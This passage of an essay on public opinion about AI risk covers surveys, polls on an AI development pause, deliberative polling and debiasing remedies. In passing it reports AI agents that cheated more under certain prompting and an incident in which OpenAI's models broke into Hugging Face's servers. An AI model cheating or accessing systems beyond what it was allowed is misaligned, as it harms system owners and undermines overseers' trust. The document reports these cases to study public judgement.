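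About half of the participants read only what the chatbot was for and then had to say what could go wrong. Poor output came up in 27.8% of their answers and invented facts in 26.7%. Few answers mentioned how companies collect and use data, though people who did not use generative AI brought this up more often. Users can see a wrong answer on the screen but not that the company copied someone's book to train the program, so public pressure may produce rules about accuracy sooner than rules about data.

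Participants also rarely mentioned malicious use, possibly because most scenarios asked them to imagine that they were the user, and few people imagine themselves as criminals. The sample was unusual too, because 93% of participants used generative AI.

When participants said in their own words who should deal with the harms, 48.9% named governments or regulators, 46.7% named AI companies, and only 11.6% named users. Some named several of these, and 29.5% wanted a joint effort. By contrast, about 65% of Americans in the survey by Eom and colleagues agreed that generative AI systems should bear responsibility for their own decisions. Courts can fine companies but not chatbots, so this view is hard to turn into a rule unless respondents were thinking of the systems' makers.

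People can also want a rule but doubt that anyone will enforce it well. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed opinion research, mostly from North America and Europe. It found general support for regulating AI, but only low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often not much more trust in governments.

Two people who see the same risk may still want different policies. Eom and colleagues found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans gave AI one of the top two ratings for risk to society, but 54.3% of Democrats and 44.6% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research. Perceived benefit cannot explain this gap, because Republicans saw slightly more benefit. The gap was smaller for industry-funded research, which 56.7% of Democrats and 52.7% of Republicans supported. Much of the gap over federal funding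 therefore probably comes from views about federal spending rather than about AI.

### From support to pressure

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon had warned that the industry had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days.

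Neither the warning nor the public's fear was new. In a YouGov survey eleven months earlier, a majority of Americans had said that AI was likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles reports that 85% of the chatbot users in that survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. These views are compatible, because one person giving up a chatbot does almost nothing to prevent extinction.

People talked more about the danger in September. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* describes two parents who approached Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on with AI. Voters and other lawmakers asked him similar questions all week. A documentary about AI risk had made less of an impact in March than its director expected, but now friends and family began to call him. About half of the customers of Ketryx, which sells compliance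 software to medical device makers, also raised worries about AI in calls that week, and its staff decided to review all their risk-management systems.

These are signs of attention, not of a change of opinion. A person may open a post and disagree with it, or ask her congressman about AI because she has worried about it for years.

Two polls from those days show how easily one could mistake a difference in wording for a change of mind. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. The polling firm published the results the day after Coxon resigned, so it probably did most of its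 interviews beforehand. Politico's survey of 2,064 adults followed on 13 to 15 September. The Blaze reports that 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know.

If both polls had measured the same thing, support for a pause would have fallen by 20 points just as the warning spread. Part of the gap comes from the undecided. Among people who took a side, support was

68 ÷ (68 + 25) = 73% in the first poll

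48 ÷ (48 + 31) = 61% in the second

That leaves a difference of 12 points. The first poll described a pause that would end once rules were in place, which sounds milder than a pause with no stated end, and it surveyed likely voters instead of all adults. To measure the resignation's effect on opinion, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question before and after it, but neither report gives an earlier result. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms, and found that headlines with such warnings made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. That makes an effect on opinion plausible, but it does not show that the resignation increased support for a pause.

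On 29 September, an executive order told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. But the Sanders and Casar bill uses "superintelligent" much more narrowly, for a program that surpasses human thinking and can resist attempts to shut it down. A voter who hears an official call a tumour-detecting program "Super Intelligence" may think the bill would ban that program, and so oppose a bill she would otherwise support.

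The new name could also make ordinary programs seem more capable, and therefore more useful or more frightening. Researchers could measure this by asking two random groups the same questions, using "AI" for one and "Super Intelligence" for the other. Without such a test, any claim about how the order affected public opinion is a guess.

### From pressure to a decision

A large majority puts little pressure on politicians if few voters care enough about the issue to vote on it. In the survey that Jain described, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Suppose that these voters divide over the Sanders and Casar bill as the whole sample did. Then 4.1% of the electorate (0.68 × 6) care about AI and support the bill, and 1.5% (0.25 × 6) care and oppose it. A candidate who comes out in favour gains at most

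4.1 − 1.5 = 2.6 percentage points

This would be enough to decide a close race but not a safe seat. The real gain would be smaller, because many of these voters would have supported the same candidate anyway. The calculation also combines two surveys. The 6% dates from May and June, so more voters may have put AI near the top after September.

Officials can also refuse what a majority wants. President Trump rejected the idea of banning superintelligence because he wants the United States to lead in AI, according to The Blaze. Politicians may also influence voters. In the Politico survey, 58% of respondents on the left and 44% on the right wanted a pause, and The Blaze suggests that the parties' different positions may partly explain the gap. A single poll cannot show whether voters followed their politicians or already held these views.

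Many decisions about AI never come before voters. Kieslich and colleagues point out that European law leaves AI companies to assess many of the risks of their own products, and that neither European nor German law requires them to consult the public. A German who wants a human judge to check every AI settlement may therefore get no chance to say so, even if most of her neighbours agree.

There is little evidence on this last step. Jungherr and colleagues say they did not observe how armies, companies or governments turn public attitudes into policy. They describe the public as conditionally permissive towards military AI, which would leave governments fairly free to use it as long as a human makes the decision to kill. A survey of voters cannot show whether public opinion would in fact stop governments from going further, so answering that question requires research on governments.

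### Road tests and surveillance

Laakasuo and colleagues think that shortcuts in public reasoning can lead to bad policy. One of their examples is the argument that self-driving cars will save enough lives to justify testing them on public roads.

The argument can be sound. Suppose that road tests kill 5 people and that the finished cars will save 1,000 lives a year. The tests then save more lives than they cost if they make the cars available earlier by more than

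5 ÷ 1,000 × 365 = about 2 days

The fair comparison is between road tests and other ways of testing. If closed tracks and simulators would have produced equally good cars by the same date, the road tests killed five people and saved nobody. Someone who hears only about the 1,000 lives may not think to make this comparison.

It is less clear that appeals to lives saved persuade the public. Participants in surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues agreed that a self-driving car should save the greater number, but they disliked a law requiring this and were much less willing to buy a car that had to follow it. Such appeals might work better on the officials who license road tests, and they can give permission whether or not the public is convinced.

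Laakasuo and colleagues also believe that people will consent to surveillance if companies present it as protection. The survey of military AI offers a little indirect support. People who were more willing to use force to defend their country accepted military AI more readily, as did people in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who distrusted Russia. Feeling threatened may therefore make people more accepting of AI.

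The link with Russia is weak, however. Each point less of trust went with at most 0.05 points more support, so even the difference between the top and the bottom of a seven-point scale comes to only

6 × 0.05 = 0.3 points

Watching an enemy army is also different from watching one's own neighbours. In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign people to two groups and describe the same street cameras to one group as protection against crime and to the other as a way to manage traffic. They would then ask both groups whether the city should install the cameras.

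### Testing in different environments

The best-supported recommendation is that institutions and laws should pay more attention to testing algorithms in different environments. Laakasuo and colleagues give the example of share-trading programs, which usually work reliably in markets with many human traders. But when many of these programs traded together without first being tested against each other, they sometimes reacted to one another's trades in unexpected ways. The researchers attribute at least three brief market crashes to these reactions.

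Vaid's experiment with AI agents supports the same conclusion. A company that had tested the agents only one at a time, without the sentence that made them cheat more, would have greatly overestimated their honesty.

Many people may not see why such tests are necessary. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% of Americans agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, and 33.3% disagreed. If the first group were right, checking the instructions would be enough. But the case for testing depends on how the systems behave, so it holds even if the psychological account of why people overlook the problem is wrong.

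A legislator still has to decide how much testing is enough. If an agent's surroundings can vary in 20 ways, each of which is either present or absent, there are

2^20 = 1,048,576

different environments, and nobody will try them all. Somebody has to choose a few thousand, and a company that tests its own product has a reason to choose ones in which the product does well.

### How far should policy follow the public?

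One reason to follow public judgement is that people often can't avoid AI. If a landlord uses a legal program, his tenant has to deal with its arguments even if she would never use one herself. Kieslich and colleagues add that how much risk to accept in return for cheaper legal help is partly a question of values. An engineer may know better than the tenant how often the program is wrong, but he has no special authority on how many wrong decisions she should put up with. He may also have an interest in the answer if he works for the company that sells the program. In their review of opinion research, Dreksler and colleagues also point out that surveys can reveal effects of AI on people's lives that are hard to measure in other ways.

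Sunstein warned that governments may regulate the risk that people can picture and neglect a larger one. Suppose chatbots that invent medical advice are in the news every week and cause 10 deaths a year, while a fault in the data behind several hospital programs causes 200 deaths a year that nobody connects. A regulator with enough inspectors to halve only one of these problems would save 5 people a year by choosing the chatbots and 100 by choosing the data fault. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that the public would choose the chatbots, since few participants thought of problems with data.

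This objection is strong when somebody knows how large the risks are. Nobody knows that for the gravest risks of AI, and the vivid risk may also be the largest. In September 2026 the danger people had in mind was extinction. If the chance of it is anywhere near the 10% that the median researcher gave for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, an official who dismissed the alarm as a reaction to the news would have ignored the biggest problem she faced.

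Following public opinion is also difficult because it depends on the question asked. A senator who wants to respect the majority on a pause in AI development could cite the 68% or the 48%. Panels of citizens who hear evidence before they answer might give more stable results, but lawmakers will rarely wait for a panel before passing a law.

Majorities can also be unfair. If most people in a city accept cameras that look for criminals only in a poor district, the residents of that district have a good objection, however large the majority. A defender of public judgement can reply that experts and companies can be just as unfair, and that voters can at least dismiss a government. Together, these points are a reason to combine public consultation with legal rights.

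Most people do not seem to want public opinion alone to decide AI policy. When Eom and colleagues asked Americans how much future debate about AI policy should focus on science and how much on the public's values, the average answer was 57% for science and 42% for values. One could divide the work in a similar way, with experts estimating how often a program fails and citizens deciding how much failure to accept and what people should get in return.

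The division works well for the housing program, where the town can count the mistaken rejections and then vote on whether there are too many. It works less well in court. Even if researchers showed that a program settles rent disputes with fewer errors than judges do, a tenant might still insist that a person hear her case. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that, for now, AI should supplement existing legal services rather than replace them. The tenant could then still have a judge, as long as the government does not use the program as an excuse to cut the number of judges.

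## What improves public judgement

Governments that give weight to the public's judgement have a reason to help people judge well. A good remedy brings people's answers closer to a stated standard, which can make them more worried or less. Suppose a hospital's AI program misses 5 of every 100 tumours. Before a class on medical AI, one patient guesses that it misses 1 and another guesses 21. Afterwards they guess 4 and 8. The class has worried the first patient and reassured the second, and both are closer to the truth. But the average guess fell from 11 to 6, so someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the class just reassured people.

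### Teaching people how AI works

Laakasuo and colleagues want schools to teach the principles behind AI systems, so that people can understand how these systems behave and control their own intuitive reactions to them. This remedy mainly targets the habit of treating AI as a tool or a person. It seems less promising against the affect heuristic because, as Laakasuo and colleagues concede, even scientifically minded people still see technologies as all good or all bad after learning more.

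Knowledge also does not always reduce worry. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, though Li and colleagues add that people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy, meaning less ability to understand and evaluate AI, were more receptive to it, partly because it seemed magical to them. A lesson that makes AI seem less magical could therefore make pupils less keen on it. That would be an improvement for a pupil who trusts a chatbot with questions it usually gets wrong, but not for one who then avoids a program that would have helped her.

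What schools teach also matters. Li and colleagues describe three sides of AI literacy: how the technology works, what it does to society, and how to use it. They cite a review that found tests of AI literacy tend to cover only one of these. A person can be very good at getting useful answers from a chatbot without knowing where the company got its training data.

In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 students and recent graduates who had already studied AI, most of them in computer science or data science at a private US university. Participants first rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as "privacy", from 1 to 5. They then rated the risk of 10 applications described without naming any danger, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits.

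Average concern was 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the applications. Concern was 3.98 for privacy but 3.14 for the smart-home assistant. The gap was largest for psychological harm, at 3.63 when named and 2.38 for an assistant that manages a person's tasks. The gap for bias was small enough to be due to chance, at 3.37 when named and 3.10 for a program that ranks job applicants.

Yu and colleagues conclude that students know the risks in the abstract but often fail to recognise them in practice. That may be right, but the ratings don't show it. A person can be very concerned about earthquakes in general and still think her own house is fairly safe. Similarly, "privacy" covers every misuse of data, while the smart-home assistant is one product. To test whether students recognise the risks, researchers could describe the assistant and ask them to list what might go wrong.

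Students of computer science and data science were more concerned about the named risks than students of other subjects, but also more willing to adopt the applications. Yu and colleagues suspect that expertise makes people overconfident. The computer science and data science students may instead have known how to limit the risks, or have chosen their subject because they liked AI. The comparison group had only 23 people.

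The survey also can't show what effect education had. Men and women in the sample were about equally concerned, although women in the general population see more risk in AI than men do. Yu and colleagues credit technical education with closing the gap, but they questioned everyone only once, and the women who chose these courses may never have been as wary as other women. A better test would randomly assign pupils to take a course now or a year later, and compare how accurately the two groups predict what real AI systems do.

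### Better questions and messages

The simplest change is to ask about risks and benefits separately, but people can still base both answers on the same general feeling about AI. The German public's ratings of risk and benefit were strongly negatively correlated even on separate scales. Asking for quantities, such as how many tumours a program misses, should help more, because people can't answer that question just by saying they dislike AI.

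Naming a concrete harm can help people who dismiss a danger because they cannot recall an example of it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports a consultancy's tests of arguments for regulating AI. The researchers had not expected to need an actual case of harm to make catastrophic risks plausible, but adding the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers made a real difference.

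The same story led participants to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, perhaps because the script included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. The test measured only whether the message was convincing, and a listener who now finds catastrophe plausible may be thinking of a film rather than the break-in.

People use numbers more easily when they can picture them. Roy-Stang and Davies cite experiments in which graphs reduced base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. For the "99% accurate" program that predicts serious crime, a drawing of 100 flagged people, only one of them a future criminal, would show at a glance how many of its alarms are false.

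In another experiment they cite, people judged probabilities more accurately when they could draw samples themselves and when they learned what causes false alarms. For the crime program, a useful explanation of false alarms might be that, as Laakasuo and colleagues point out, some people buy heat lamps to grow vegetables rather than cannabis.

The best format for asking about the risk of extinction is less clear. Members of the public gave far lower estimates when they answered in odds and saw the odds of rare events such as an asteroid strike. The examples may have helped them express a small number, or may have led them to choose numbers close to the examples. Since nobody knows the true risk, researchers would have to test the formats on risks with known frequencies, such as dying in a car crash, and see which produces the most accurate estimates.

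### Structured thinking

Roy-Stang and Davies looked for a remedy for each of the biases they considered most relevant to AI. The table shows some of what they found.

| Bias | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Small rewards for correct answers | Errors fell from 58% to 33% |
| Conjunction fallacy | Consulting other participants | 34% errors with one other person, 17.2% with two |
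| Anchoring (staying too close to the first number one hears) | Listing reasons why that number is irrelevant | Less bias in an experiment |
| Anchoring | Knowing about the bias | No improvement |
| Overconfidence | Feedback on earlier mistakes | Some improvement, but confidence still far from accurate |
| Hindsight bias (thinking afterwards that an event was predictable) | Rereading one's earlier reasoning | Less bias in a laboratory |
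| Following the crowd | A warning about the bias | No improvement in financial decisions |
| Framing (preferring "200 saved" to "400 dead" out of 600) | None found | |

Warnings alone did little to reduce anchoring and herd behaviour, while several of the successful remedies gave people a task. Telling people about their biases may therefore not be enough to improve how they reason about AI. Suppose a pollster asks a woman whether AI will match human abilities before 2050 and then asks her for a year. She says 2081, though she would have said 2200 if nobody had mentioned 2050. Telling her about anchoring will probably not help. It could help to ask her why 2050 might be irrelevant, or to leave the year out of the question.

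The figures for consultation suggest how talking helps. Imagine that a group gets the answer wrong only if every member would have got it wrong alone. With an individual error rate of 58%, the expected rates are

two people: 0.58 × 0.58 = 34%

three people: 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 = 20%

These figures are close to the actual 34% and 17.2%. One person who sees the right answer can apparently convince the others, because anyone can check the answer to a problem that tests for the conjunction fallacy. A group can't check whether AI will cause a catastrophe in the same way, so its most confident member may win the argument instead.

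To counter scope insensitivity, Roy-Stang and Davies recommend estimating how many people each option would affect and comparing the costs. This is sensible advice for officials who can do the calculations, but it may help the public less. When Coleman and colleagues taught people to multiply probability by size, the participants' priorities did not change. Roy-Stang and Davies offer no general remedy for optimism and pessimism because both vary so much between people and situations.

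Most of this evidence comes from laboratories and concerns topics other than AI. Roy-Stang and Davies call for field tests in places where people make decisions about AI, such as government agencies and AI companies. Voters' judgement is harder to improve, because a company can pay its forecasters for accuracy or make them record their reasons, but nobody can require this of voters forming opinions about chatbots.

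### Citizens who deliberate

Organised deliberation combines several of these remedies. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative sample, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss proposals in small groups and question a panel of experts. They then repeat the survey. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, organisers have run more than 150 such polls in 50 countries. A citizens' jury or assembly is usually smaller and writes recommendations.

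Deliberation seems to make people more willing to accept AI if certain conditions are met. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports a similar result from eight discussion groups in Australia, where most participants ended up saying they "somewhat support" AI in healthcare.

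Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier research also found that deliberative polls can increase optimism about AI. In a Meta-sponsored forum on chatbots, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the views of users and non-users generally moved closer together.

Some studies of public deliberation report how much participants' views changed. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a workshop in Taiwan where 53.1% of participants changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, but only 30.0% changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. On a related topic, *Societal views on using risk-based innovations to inform cancer screening* reports that the number of jurors who supported using risk assessments in decisions about cancer care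 rose from 12 to 17 out of 24.

The share of people who change their answer is hard to interpret by itself. If half of a group changes sides but equal numbers go each way, overall support stays the same. People also sometimes give a different answer when asked again, for no particular reason. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1% of participants changed their rating of a policy after an AI program helped them reflect on it, compared with 17.4% of the control group, so the program accounts for only about 13 percentage points.

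The best design for measuring the effect of deliberation includes a control group that answers the survey twice without deliberating. If support for a rule rises by 12 points among participants and by 5 in the control group, deliberation accounts for about 7 points. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of this kind from October 2025. The poll covered Colorado's law on programs that make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. It compared 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67.

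It is less clear how long the changes last, because organisers usually repeat the survey as soon as the discussion ends. In a project that was not about AI, Fishkin (*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*) used a one-year follow-up during US midterm elections to study whether deliberation had influenced how people voted. A follow-up on AI would be harder to interpret, since participants who have changed their minds again after a year may have forgotten the discussion or may be reacting to new products.

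### When debiasing becomes persuasion

Anyone who sets out to correct the public's biases may end up promoting their own opinion. Roy-Stang and Davies inadvertently provide an example. They suggest that organisations working on AI safety test whether messages about gains work better than messages about losses, as measured by likes, shares, donations and job applications. These figures measure how much support a message wins, not whether it helps readers judge AI more accurately.

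Deliberation is open to the same objection. If the experts tell a jury how accurate a program is and barely mention its limits, the jurors will probably trust it too much, however freely they talk afterwards. *Community perspectives on health AI* (Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) describes five deliberations in Michigan where members of the research team gave the expert presentations. Of the 159 participants, 47% worked in healthcare, so they were not a typical group of patients.

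Participants also influence each other. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that groups tended to move towards positions that members had supported aloud, and more so when speakers justified them well. New arguments had no such effect. People were probably both conforming and learning, because conformity alone would not explain why the quality of the reasons mattered, and if people were only learning, new arguments should have helped.

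Organisers can guard against much of this, in part by choosing participants by lot and correcting for who volunteers. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, whose organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing to give up four days. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. A weighted draw of 40 people partly corrected this, but it could not bring in the nine tenths of those contacted who never replied.

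The question should allow participants to say no. An Australian jury on healthcare considered under what circumstances, "if any", doctors should use AI to detect disease. The forum with participants from the United States and India asked how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, which assumes that they should. Its partners included Meta, Microsoft and other companies with an interest in the answer. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance. This is a real safeguard, but participants can still be misled if the question assumes that companies should deploy agents.

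Outsiders can also assess the whole event. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* presents a checklist for citizens' juries and tries it out on the Australian jury. In a stronger test, two organisers with opposite views would prepare separate briefings for randomly chosen groups. If the groups reached opposite conclusions, the briefings would be the main cause of the difference.

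*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls to judge how chatbots influence people's opinions. It treats a chatbot's influence as more acceptable if it moves opinions in the direction that balanced discussion would. This is a better standard than the beliefs of the chatbot's maker, but any bias in the original poll will affect the assessment of every chatbot tested against it.

Organisers can also ask participants factual questions before and after the event. If people learn how often a hiring program rejects good applicants but still disagree about whether companies should use it, the event has informed them without making the decision for them. If their opinions change a lot without any gain in knowledge, persuasion or group pressure is the more likely explanation.
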